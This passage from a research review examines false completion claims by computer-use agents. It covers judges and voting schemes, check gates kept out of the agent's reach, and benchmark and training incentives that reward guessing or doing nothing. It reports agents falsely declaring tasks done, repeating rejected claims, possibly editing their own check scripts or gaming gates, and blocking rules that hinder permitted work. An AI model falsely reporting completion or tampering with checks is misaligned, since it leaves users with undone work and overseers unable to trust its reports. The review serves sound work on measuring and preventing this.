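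4. If the judge rejects the claim, its reasons go into the agent's record and the run continues. The harness also overrides an approval if the judge lists missing steps or expresses doubt.

In one run, the user asked for a red slide number. The agent changed one master slide, the template that sets the look of other slides, and declared the task done. The judge rejected the claim because the number was still grey and the file was unsaved. The agent then searched for instructions, learned that a presentation can have several master slides, and changed the second one. The judge rejected the second claim because the file was still unsaved, and accepted the third after the agent pressed Ctrl+S.

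The loop breaker runs after every action and has three tiers.

| Trigger | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| The same action on the same target produces no visible change twice | Switch to another way of interacting, for example from clicking to a keyboard shortcut |
| The same screen appears three times in a row | Change strategy, for example from menus to editing the file with a program |
| A separate model call reviews the recent steps and returns "switch" | Choose an alternative, because the harness bans the repeated action |

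The first tier would miss the file dialog loop in *MatToolBench* because the agent never made the same click twice in a row. The second would catch it only if the screens between the clicks looked alike. The third could catch it if the reviewing model, which reads the whole recent history, recognised the pattern.

Han and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and didn't test others. The agent can't declare a task infeasible on the basis of repetition alone. It needs separate evidence, so that it doesn't call a feasible task infeasible because of a broken button.

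### What VLAA-GUI changed

With Sonnet 4.6 and 100 steps, the full system scored 71.67% on OSWorld. Removing the completion check lowered the score to 68.81%, a difference of about ten tasks, while removing the loop breaker left it almost unchanged at 71.63%. The check's effect depends heavily on the model and the step budget, as the next table shows. In each pair, the first number is without the check and the second is with it. The numbers of failed tasks are calculated from the published percentages.

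| Model and step budget | False completions | All failed tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, 15 steps | 73 → 63 | 136 → 126 | about 62% → 64.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6, 50 steps | 98 → 86 | 111 → 101 | 68.5% → 71.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6, 100 steps | 105 → 91 | 110 → 99 | 68.8% → 71.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 steps | 63 → 28 | 163 → 204 | about 54% → 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 50 steps | 97 → 72 | 121 → 137 | 66.0% → 63.1% |
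| Gemini 3 Flash, 100 steps | 102 → 100 | 111 → 116 | 67.3% → 68.8% |

For Sonnet, the check removed 10 to 14 false completions at each budget, and the number of failed tasks fell by about the same amount. For Gemini 3 Flash with 15 steps, it removed 35 false completions, but the number of failed tasks rose by about 41. Flash needs more steps to finish a task, and it used some of its 15 to satisfy the check. At 50 steps, the drop in false completions still did not justify the added failures.

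Han and colleagues report that, at 100 steps, the share of Flash's failures ending in a false completion fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. The share fell mainly because failures of other kinds increased. The number of false completions fell only from 102 to 100.

Flash also loops more than Sonnet, so the loop breaker helps it more. The breaker reduced the share of steps Flash spent in loops from 4.9% to 2.8%, and Sonnet's share from 3.2% to 2.1%. These shares are far below 66% because they cover every run, including short and successful ones. Flash's score rose by 1.8 points with a limit of 100 steps and by 4.2 points with a limit of 50, but fell by 6.2 points with a limit of 15, which left too few steps to try another route.

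The completion check and the loop breaker helped more on WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of 154 Windows tasks. With 50 steps, Flash scored 60.4% with the full system, 51.3% without the completion check and 52.6% without the loop breaker. On OSWorld, the loop breaker also helped Flash at 50 steps, but the completion check hurt it.

### Letting further samples vote on "done"

The judge in VLAA-GUI outputs a written explanation with its rejection, and the agent has to use it to choose a different action. Small models are bad at using this feedback. Lee and Choi gave Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B a verifier and a loop breaker modelled on VLAA-GUI's. After the verifier rejected a completion claim, the agent declared the task done again 73.4% of the time. After a loop warning, it repeated the same action 61.5% of the time. The loop breaker raised the success rate from 35.3% to 37.0%, but the verifier lowered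 it to 34.2%.

The same model can often produce a better action when the harness samples it again, because its output is partly random. When Qwen was looping, four samples from the same screen gave four different actions in 47.7% of cases and four identical actions in only 8.4%. The four actions were usually of the same type, so they differed mostly in where to click or what to type.

CANDID, Lee and Choi's system, uses these samples in two places. When a simple rule suspects a loop and the model confirms it, the harness draws four candidate actions, removes any that repeat the loop or declare the task done, and lets the model choose from the rest. In one run, the agent had been pressing Enter repeatedly on a licence screen, and this process led it to type "n" instead.

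When the agent proposes "done", the harness draws four more samples from the same screen and history. It accepts "done" only if all four valid samples are also "done". If any sample is a click or a wait, the harness discards the "done" votes and the agent takes one of the other actions.

Suppose each sample independently votes to continue with probability *p*. The claim then survives with probability (1 − *p*)⁴.

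- If *p* is 0.2, the claim survives 0.8⁴, or about 41% of the time.
- If *p* is 0.02, it survives 0.98⁴, or about 92% of the time.

The calculation assumes that every sample has the same chance of voting to continue and that the votes are independent. This is reasonable for a single screen, since the harness draws the samples separately from the same input. But *p* varies between screens, so an average value of *p* can't predict the overall rate exactly. Samples drawn separately can also share an error. If the model misreads the screen in a way that makes the task look finished, all five answers are likely to be wrong.

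The survival rate also applies to each attempt separately. With *p* at 0.2, if the agent makes a false claim three times on similar screens, at least one gets through about 79% of the time. The rule therefore works best if the extra actions change something between claims.

Lee and Choi measured how often the four samples agreed on "done" before deciding which controls each model should get. The table gives success rates on OSWorld without and with CANDID, averaged over five trials.

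| Model | All samples agreed on "done" | Controls used | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.2% | Loop recovery | 32.8% → 34.8% | 33.4% → 35.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 78.2% | Both | 35.3% → 38.8% | 35.4% → 39.7% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 40.8% | Vote on "done" | 27.2% → 31.1% | 26.1% → 30.6% |

By the formula, OpenCUA's rate of 40.8% corresponds to *p* = 0.2, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen's rate of 88.2% to about 0.03. Voting is of little use for a model whose samples almost always agree, so Qwen got only loop recovery. The gains range from 2.0 to 4.5 points, and the smallest are only slightly larger than the spread between trials.

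In the main runs, the vote overturned 45.7% of the larger Qwen model's completion claims, about twice the share its 78.2% agreement rate would suggest. A likely reason is that the model repeats rejected claims, so doubtful screens go to a vote more often than clear ones.

On OpenCUA with 100 steps, a majority vote overturned only 5.5% of completion claims and raised the success rate by about one point. Requiring a unanimous vote to accept a claim overturned about half of them and raised the success rate by 4.5 points, or about 16 tasks. It also cut false completions from 241 to 172, but the number of runs that hit the step limit rose from 19 to 65. Far more of the avoided false completions therefore ended at the step limit than in success.

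Reducing only one of these failures can make the other worse. For the larger Qwen model, loop recovery alone reduced loops but increased false completions, while the vote alone did the opposite. Using both gave the best average score. When Lee and Choi sampled candidates at every step instead of only at suspicious ones, false completions fell from 97 to 44, but the number of runs that reached the limit rose from 135 to 239 and the success rate fell to 23.5%.

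Lee and Choi found that the vote still accepted about 74% of false claims, compared with 85% for the verifier modelled on VLAA-GUI's. They used each task's final result as a proxy for whether the claim was right.

### Model judges that agree too readily

A model that reviews a finished run tends to approve it. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call this agreement bias in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. They gave model judges the screenshots and actions from about 1,300 runs on OSWorld and VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that involve images, and compared the judges' verdicts with the results of the benchmarks' scoring scripts.

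The judges approved most successful runs, but they also approved many failed ones. Some judges invented reasons for their verdicts. For instance, when an agent searched for a product and bought the first result, a judge accepted this as buying the cheapest.

The bias persisted when the judge and the agent were different models. Taking the majority of several verdicts from the same judge hardly helped. On failed VisualWebArena runs, a typical judge's verdict was right only 48% of the time, so a majority of its verdicts is no more reliable than a single one. Limiting judges to "success" or "failure" made the results worse, because they then tended to count partial successes as full ones.

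The team's remedy, Self-Grounded Verification, splits the judgement into two calls.

1. The model receives the task and the first screenshot, and describes what a good run would look like. It hasn't yet seen what the agent did, so the agent's actions can't influence the description.
2. The model receives the full run together with its own description, and gives a verdict.

The table gives results for four judges, first with an ordinary prompt and then with the two-step method.

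| Judge | Successful runs approved | Failed runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% → 92% | 40% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 88% | 55% → 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% → 87% | 64% → 78% |
| GPT-5 | 86% → 85% | 78% → 87% |

All four judges rejected more of the failed runs and approved slightly fewer of the successful ones. The stronger judges were less biased to begin with, so newer models may need the method less. But the bias was worse for runs by stronger agents, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

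Agents completed more tasks when the judge was more accurate. Letting a judge send UI-TARS-1.5 back to work during a task raised its success rate on OSWorld from 22% to 24% with the ordinary prompt and to 27% with the two-step method. On VisualWebArena, another agent's success rate rose from 45% to 46% with the ordinary prompt and to 54% with the two-step method.

Agreement bias probably explains part of VLAA-GUI's results. Its judge is the same model as the agent, and 91 of Sonnet's 99 failures at 100 steps ended with the judge accepting a false completion. The judge's prompt requires direct evidence and tells it to reject when in doubt, so strict wording alone doesn't remove the bias. Some of these failures may also involve faults that no screenshot shows, such as wrong contents in a file.

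### When a check spoils correct work

If a judge wrongly rejects a finished task, the agent has to keep acting and may spoil the result, for example by reordering a table that was already sorted. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this risk for agents that revise an answer whenever a checker rejects it.

Let *b* be the probability that the current result is right. A repair fixes a wrong result with probability α and spoils a right one with probability β. Another repair changes the probability of a right result by

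(1 − *b*)α − *b*β,

which is positive only if *b* is below α/(α + β). If repairs fix 30% of wrong results and spoil 10% of right ones, the limit is 75%. A result that is 60% likely to be right gains 6 points from another repair, while one that is 90% likely to be right loses 6.

The team's system, VRR-Stop, estimates these probabilities from repeated verdicts and a few hundred labelled examples, and stops when another repair would do harm on average. In a stress test on school maths problems with a deliberately unsuitable repair prompt, 70.0% of the initial answers were right, but only 11.6% were right after five forced repairs. With VRR-Stop, 72.2% were right, after an average of 0.72 repairs per problem. The difference from making no repairs is small and could be chance.

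A better checker doesn't solve this problem if the harness forces repairs. With a much more accurate checker, forced repairs still cut the share of correct answers from 72.7% to 9.7%. But in a more favourable setting, five repairs raised it from 74.0% to 87.5%. These experiments used maths, code and tool calls, not screens.

Results so far suggest that this danger is smaller in screen-based tasks. In tests of Self-Grounded Verification during runs, the judge wrongly rejected correct work in 7.4% of tasks, but only 0.8% of tasks went from success to failure as a result. Most of the wrongly rejected agents did some extra checking and still finished correctly.

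A rejection is also evidence that the work is wrong. Suppose 73% of an agent's completion claims are true, roughly the rate for Sonnet with VLAA-GUI, and a judge performs as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with the two-step method. About 30% of the claims the judge rejects would then be true, well below the 75% limit in the example above. Continuing after one rejection makes sense at these rates, but it is harder to justify after a fifth, because the agent may have little left to try.

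Wu and colleagues also tested a fallback that keeps the old answer unless a new one receives at least five more approvals out of eight. On a desktop, this requires a way to restore the old state, such as a saved copy of the document. The harness can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

### Checks the agent can't influence

VLAA-GUI's judge and CANDID's vote both depend on the agent's own model. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) requires the check to be separate from the agent. In its design, a worker attempts the task, a gate decides whether the result passes, and a budget limits the number of attempts.

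The gate is an ordinary program that reads the result but not the worker's account of it. The worker can't write to the gate's code or reference data. A run ends as done only if the gate passes the result, whatever the worker claims. If the budget runs out first, the harness reports that the worker failed. If the gate's own files are missing, it reports a fault in the check instead. A missing or empty result counts as a rejection, because otherwise the worker could avoid the check by producing nothing.

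A check on an agent's work has to run where the agent can't change it, for example on the machine that hosts the virtual desktop. A test in the same project as the work doesn't qualify, since the agent could edit it. Neither does a script on the desktop that a computer-use agent controls, if the agent can open a terminal and edit the script.

A fixed program also gives the same verdict each time it checks the same result, so an agent can't get a rejected result accepted just by declaring the task done again, as it can when the check is a partly random vote.

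Bhardwaj and colleagues allow a model judge only alongside a checking program, and the result must pass both. Because the judge can't overturn the program's rejections, adding it never increases false acceptances, but it can increase the number of correct results sent back.

A program that catches every familiar kind of error can still be a poor check, because it may miss unfamiliar ones. The team tested its gates by damaging correct results and counting how many damaged versions passed. After it repaired the gates, none of 209 damaged versions passed. It then froze the gates and tried new kinds of damage, and 23.3% of the damaged versions passed.

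They also found 47 gates in their own collection that passed when the thing to be checked was absent. The same mistake in a screen task would be to check that an inbox contains no unread emails, which an agent could satisfy by deleting them all. Another fault is letting the worker supply the value that the gate checks. If the agent reports where it saved a file and the program looks only there, the check could pass even though the file is in the wrong folder.

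For screen tasks, a separate check is possible when the result leaves a trace that a program can read without going through the agent.

| Request | What an outside program could read | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Export a report to PDF | The file on the disk | Whether it is the right version of the report |
| Change a program's setting | The value in the settings file | A change that needs a restart to take effect |
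| Email the report to Dana | The sent folder on the mail server | Whether the user meant this Dana |
| Buy the cheapest phone case | The order, if the shop gives access to it | Whether a cheaper case was on sale |
| Make a slide look better | Nothing that settles the question | Whether the user likes it |

OSWorld's scoring scripts are checks of this kind, but a user's new request has no script. Another model could write one before the run starts and keep it where the agent can't change it, but that model might misread the request in the same way as the agent. Scripts can also be too lenient. Andrade and colleagues found that some benchmark scripts accepted a purchase of the cheapest product even if it was the first search result and the agent had bought it without comparing prices.

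## How costs, training and scoring shape the choice

Checking an agent's work takes time, and asking the user a question takes their attention. Whether either is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. Engineers worked out how to weigh these factors decades before computer-use agents existed.

### When asking is better than declaring the task done

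Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes a tradeoff in pattern recognition. A machine that sorts images into categories can reject a doubtful image, typically by passing it to a person. Rejecting more images prevents errors but leaves more work for people. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states Chow's rule as rejecting an input when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting.

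The same comparison applies to an agent that is about to declare a task done. Suppose a user asks for the latest sales figures in a report, and the computer has two plausible spreadsheets. The agent has used one, which is the right one with probability *p*. A correct report is worth *V* to the user, and a false completion carries a loss of *L*. Asking which spreadsheet to use carries a penalty of *c* and always reveals the right one.

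| Choice | Right spreadsheet | Wrong spreadsheet | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the task done | *V* | −*L* | *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* |
| Ask the user | *V* − *c* | *V* − *c* | *V* − *c* |

Declaring the task done is better than asking only if

*p* > 1 − *c*/(*V* + *L*).

If *V* is 1 and *L* is 4, a wrong report does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. If the user is in a meeting and a question does 0.5 units of harm, the threshold is 0.90. If the user is at the screen and can answer at a glance, the harm might be 0.05, and the threshold rises to 0.99. An agent that is 95% sure should therefore ask the user at the screen but not the user in the meeting.

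If nobody can answer, the agent can still admit that it isn't sure of the result. If that admission is worth 0, declaring the task done is better only when *p* exceeds *L*/(*V* + *L*), which is 0.8 here. Kumar and colleagues audited completion claims and found that about 80.7% were true. At these values, the average claim was worth 0.807 − 0.193 × 4, or about 0.035, hardly more than an admission of failure.

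Continuing can also be worthwhile. If another check finds a share *d* of wrong results and the agent then fixes them, the check adds (1 − *p*) × *d* × (*V* + *L*) on average, provided it doesn't spoil correct work. With *p* at 0.8, *d* at 0.5, *V* at 1 and *L* at 4, the gain is 0.5, half the value of a correct report. The time and compute needed to open and read the finished file are usually worth much less than that.

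Whether to declare the task infeasible also depends on *q*, the probability that the task can't be done. Suppose a correct declaration is worth 1 and a false one is worth −1, because the user gives up on something possible. An agent that puts *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.3 can expect −1.5 from declaring the task done and −0.4 from declaring it infeasible. It does better to say that it didn't finish and list what it tried.

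### Horvitz's two thresholds

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this reasoning to an assistant called LookOut. It was trained on about 1,000 email messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. When a user opened an email in Microsoft Outlook, LookOut read it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

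Suppose each option has the following values, on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on whether the user wants the help.

| Option | User wants help | User doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

With these illustrative values, doing nothing is best if the probability is below about 27%, acting is best if it is above about 71%, and asking is best in between.

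Both thresholds depend on the circumstances. The program should be surer before acting when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program can act with less certainty. LookOut let users set the thresholds themselves. It also delayed its offer until users were likely to be ready, based on data on how long people read a message before turning to the calendar.

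LookOut could safely do nothing because the user was at the keyboard and could carry on by hand. Someone who has delegated a task to a computer-use agent may have walked away, so if the agent does nothing, the work may stay undone without the user knowing. For the agent, the closest safe equivalent to doing nothing is to report that the task is unfinished.

### What the calculation leaves out

The thresholds assume that the agent knows *p*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. A harness could similarly treat short and long runs differently. In the audit by Kumar and colleagues, 88% of claims made after short runs were right, but only 41% of those made after long runs were. If a question cost 0.7, the threshold would be 0.86, so the harness could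 accept claims after short runs and ask the user to check the result after long ones.

The agent's own confidence may be a poor predictor of failure. Kumar and colleagues found that the probabilities the model assigned to its own words didn't predict whether a run would fail. The total amount of text it produced was a much better predictor. When one failed and one successful run were picked at random, the model had produced more text in the failed run about 80% of the time.

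The team also built an alarm that monitors a run from outside for signs such as repeated screens and remarks like "not working". They set it so that no more than 10% of successful runs should trigger it. It flagged 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end, so a run without an alarm can't be counted as a success. Using the alarm to decide which runs to pass to a stronger planning model raised the number of solved tasks from 290 to 305 out of 361.

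The calculation also treats the choice as a single decision at the end, although an agent makes many guesses along the way. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt* that an unverified assumption at step two carries into every later step. If an agent guesses ten separate details and each guess is 95% likely to be right, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. Each guess is above the 0.90 threshold, but one message that settled all ten would be well worth a cost of 0.5.

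The example also assumes that the user knows the answer and replies, but the user may misunderstand the question or choose the wrong spreadsheet. The fifth question of the afternoon is also more annoying than the first. If the agent has already sent the report to a client, the reply comes too late to prevent the harm.

When an error would be very harmful, the threshold is so close to 1 that a fixed rule is more practical than an estimate. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that the harness block the next action if a required detail is missing, the agent can't confirm the current state, or the user hasn't approved a high-impact step. The agent then asks, makes one limited check or hands over. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios, such rules blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions but also hindered some legitimate work, leaving 75% to 92% of the authorised scenarios usable.

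### What benchmarks reward

In OSWorld, a false completion scores zero, and so does admitting failure on a feasible task, which amounts to setting *L* to 0. The threshold for claiming success instead of admitting failure is also 0, so an agent loses no points by declaring every unfinished task done. With no user to ask, an agent gains by declaring a task infeasible only if it thinks infeasibility is more likely than success.

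*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves the equivalent result for tests of knowledge and reasoning. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call the corresponding incentive for agents compliance bias. An agent that guesses a missing detail may earn the point, while one that pauses to check uses steps and may run out of them. They cite Kapoor and colleagues, who observed that graders of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks the user's credit card details.

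These arguments show which actions the scoring rewards, but not that agents respond to the scores, since a model doesn't choose its training and may never see a benchmark's scoring rules. Companies that select models by their scores could still end up with agents that guess.

### Scoring points by doing nothing

An agent that declared every task infeasible at its first step would pass 27 of the 361 tasks in OSWorld-Verified (7.5%). It would have scored 8.1% on the original 369 tasks, 30 of which were impossible, when the best real agent scored about 12%. These points matter much less now that the best agents score above 80%, but they still affect comparisons among weak agents.

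The problem was worse in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests customer service agents that talk to a simulated customer and use software tools instead of a screen. The benchmark compares the final state of a database with the state a correct agent would leave. Some requests are impossible by design, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the correct agent leaves the database unchanged.

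An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that these tasks made up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. A program that returned empty replies therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

Zhu and colleagues found a related fault in WebArena, where the model that judges "N/A" tasks accepted an empty reply. OSWorld is stricter because the agent has to declare the task infeasible. But the agent doesn't have to give a reason, so the benchmark can't distinguish an agent that searched the program's menus from one that gave up immediately.

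An agent can also score zero for correctly declaring a task infeasible. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 browser tasks. Where a site had removed a function the task needed, an agent that declared the task infeasible would get no credit, because the benchmark still listed it as feasible.

### Charging for false claims

A benchmark could penalize false completions. The table recalculates the scores of the two agents that Kumar and colleagues audited, giving one point for each solved task and subtracting a penalty for each false completion. It also includes a hypothetical agent that declares every task infeasible. For UI-TARS, the table uses the overall solve rate that Kumar and colleagues report, 32.1%, rather than the 31.3% from the breakdown of its runs given earlier.

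| Agent | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent built on qwen3.7-plus | 80.3% | 62.6% | 9.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 32.1% | −0.6% | −98.6% |
| Always "infeasible" | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

At a penalty of 4, the strong agent barely beats one that never tries. A benchmark with such a penalty would also have to deduct points when an agent declares a feasible task infeasible. Even a deduction of 0.1 points per task would put the agent that never tries below zero.

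*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and "I don't know" scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than *t* sure. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 4 and 9, and 4 is the penalty used above. With the penalty stated, evaluators can test one model at several thresholds and see whether it becomes more cautious as the penalty rises. The paper recommends adding stated penalties to established benchmarks, because a separate honesty test has little influence if every other score rewards guessing.

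Some newer benchmarks partly deter cheating. In *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of long computer-use tasks, the judge gives partial credit for working results but none for effort. If it finds cheating and can quote the evidence, it sets the whole score to zero. This takes away points the agent had earned, but it doesn't deter an agent that already expects to score zero.

*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes a test for agents that investigate cyberattacks. An agent loses a point for each wrong claim about the state of a system and for each claim without evidence. Deductions for wrong claims are capped at 20% of the points available for that part of the test, so wrong claims beyond the cap bring no further penalty.

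### Scoring the questions

If a simulated user always replies and the benchmark counts only success, an agent loses almost nothing by asking questions. *MobileWorld* (2025), a benchmark of 201 phone tasks, therefore also scores the quality of the agent's questions. In 45 of the tasks, annotators removed a necessary detail, such as an email address, and checked that it wasn't on the phone.

For each of these 45 tasks, the agent earns 1 divided by the number of questions it asked if it succeeds, and 0 if it fails or never asks. Its score is the total of these points divided by the sum of 45 and the number of other tasks on which it asked anything. An agent that solved all 45 with one question each would score 1, or 45/65 (about 0.69) if it also asked needless questions on 20 other tasks.

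| Agent's planning model | Success on the 45 tasks | Questions per task | Question quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.2% | 1.11 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS | 32.4% | 1.22 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.4% | 0.36 | 0.19 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of these late-2025 models on tasks that needed no question, at 55.6%, but it rarely asked when it had to, so being good at operating a phone evidently doesn't make a model ask when it should.

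A low quality score is harder to interpret because it can have different causes. GPT-5 solved 28 of the 45 tasks, so it would have scored 0.62 if it had asked one question on each of those and none on any other task. Its shortfall could come entirely from second questions on the solved tasks, or entirely from needless questions on about 25 other tasks. The formula also penalizes ten needless questions on one task the same as a single one, so it does little to discourage more needless questions after the first.

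*AmbiBench* (2026) penalizes questions that ask the user for a decision without listing the options. *iPrefBench* (2026) separates details that only the user knows from those the agent could work out from the user's history. It can therefore detect both needless questions and failures to ask necessary ones, which a test without a user history can't do reliably. By default, the best agent asked for just 44.3% of the details it could get only from the user.

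In one experiment in *MemU-Bench* (2026), a large Qwen model could ask the user for rough clues about missing details. Its success rate rose from 13.6% to 39.0%, while its step efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.62. A measure that combines success with path length still rose from 9.7 to 24.1, so by that measure the questions were worth the extra steps. A memory of the user's earlier activity did better still, with 52.5% success and an efficiency of 0.90.

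### What the training examples contain

Agents usually learn first by imitating recorded runs. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* describes the common practice as copying the actions of successful expert runs. An agent trained this way gets no guidance for the screens it reaches after a mistake.

The filtering also removes most occasions for stopping or asking. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* describes a check that rejects a training task before any agent attempts it if the task needs an unsupported function, has an ambiguous goal or lacks something it depends on. Discarding such tasks makes sense when the aim is to teach clicking, but they are also the ones in which an agent should declare the task infeasible or ask a question. For web tasks, the team also removes redundant waits from the recorded runs.

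Examples of these actions would be rare even without the filters. Only about 1.2% of the screenshots that Ai and colleagues collected for InquireMobile called for the user's involvement. An agent declares a task done only once per run, and runs averaged about 19 actions in the audit by Kumar and colleagues, so this declaration is around one action in 19. If training gives every action equal weight, the decision to stop has little influence on what the model learns.

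The third training stage of UI-Venus-2 partly corrects for this. A stronger "teacher" model scores the agent's proposed actions. If the agent chose the wrong type of action, training concentrates on the type and ignores the details, because a click's coordinates don't matter if the agent shouldn't have clicked. This should help with waiting and asking, where choosing the type is most of the decision. The reported benchmark gains are in overall success, so they don't show whether it did.

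Adding suitable examples to an agent's training can change its behaviour. InquireMobile asked correctly far more often after imitation training, as described earlier. The continuation training in *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* also addresses early stopping. A model extracts written guidance from earlier runs, and the agent follows this guidance while generating new training runs. Adding observable success criteria to the guidance raised the trained model's OSWorld score from 43.2% to 45.7%, a difference of about nine tasks. This gain is consistent with fewer false completions, but the score counts all failures together.

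Examples of infeasible tasks are harder to collect, because someone has to establish that no route works. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do* (2026) describes a way to create them for agents that use software tools. Its pipeline runs several agents on a task, keeps the successful runs, and removes the tools that all of them used. The result depends on the sample of runs, since the task may still be feasible by a route that none of the agents found. The desktop equivalent would be to remove a menu entry or a permission, but desktops usually have more alternative routes.

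Training on such examples may also teach the model to recognise only similar cases, as seems to have happened with the model that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned.

### Rewards that ignore how a run ends

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task and receives a reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) notes that checks on the final state, such as whether a form was submitted, miss much of what users want. It recommends also rewarding agents for following a correct process and being able to recover from mistakes.

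When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, an agent gets the same reward for falsely claiming success as for honestly admitting failure. If every training task is feasible, declaring failure is never rewarded, while declaring success sometimes is. Training will then tend to make claims of success more likely, including on screens where they are wrong. This follows from the reward, but it is unknown how much it contributes to false completions by commercial agents, because their makers generally don't publish training details.

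A large penalty for false claims could cause the opposite problem. With the values used earlier, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time would average 0.3 − 0.7 × 4 = −2.5 per claim, and 0 by giving up. It would probably learn to give up at once and stop discovering how to do the tasks. A trainer could start with a small penalty and raise it as the agent improves.

Some judges used for training consider how a run ends. *OS-Themis* (2026) instructs its judge to blame the final step if every earlier step was sound but the goal is unmet. The step-level judge in *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* marks an action as incorrect if the agent keeps acting after completing the task. Its run-level judge has a separate category for runs in which the agent correctly identified the task as infeasible. The team uses those runs to improve its rules for generating tasks, not as direct training labels, so a correct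 declaration of infeasibility earns no reward from that judge.

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that scores each run on seven scales, including how infeasible the goal was, how ambiguous it was, and how much of the task the agent completed. A small statistical model combines the seven scores into one, and the reward adds a term for the quality of the individual steps. An agent can therefore earn a graded reward instead of all or nothing.

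The team trained agents on three groups of OSWorld tasks with GRPO, using either this judge or OSWorld's own scoring scripts for the reward. On test tasks, the agents trained with the judge succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often on average than those trained with the scripts. The difference is almost three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Agents trained with *OS-Themis* did slightly worse than those trained with the scripts for one model and clearly worse for the other.

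The 3.3 points measure overall success, so they don't show that the agents became better at stopping. Every step in a run also receives the same training signal, so a premature `DONE` is penalized no more than the good clicks before it.

Training an agent on a judge's verdicts reinforces any false completions the judge approves. Wan and colleagues tested their judge on 278 tasks that they chose because the outcome was hard to determine. Of the runs the judge approved, 68.6% had succeeded, compared with 80.3% of those a human expert approved. The error rate would probably be lower on ordinary tasks, but an agent in training makes many attempts and can learn to repeat whatever the judge wrongly approves.

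Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that training on human ratings is another reason agents press on without the information they need. People who rate a model's answers tend to prefer confident ones, and research has found that models trained on such ratings adjust their answers to please the user. That research measured the effect in conversation. Its extension to agents is an inference, and none of the work they cite has tested it on a desktop.

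Gaps in training can't be the whole explanation, because changing only the prompt made GPT-5 stop correctly far more often in the tests by Huang and colleagues.
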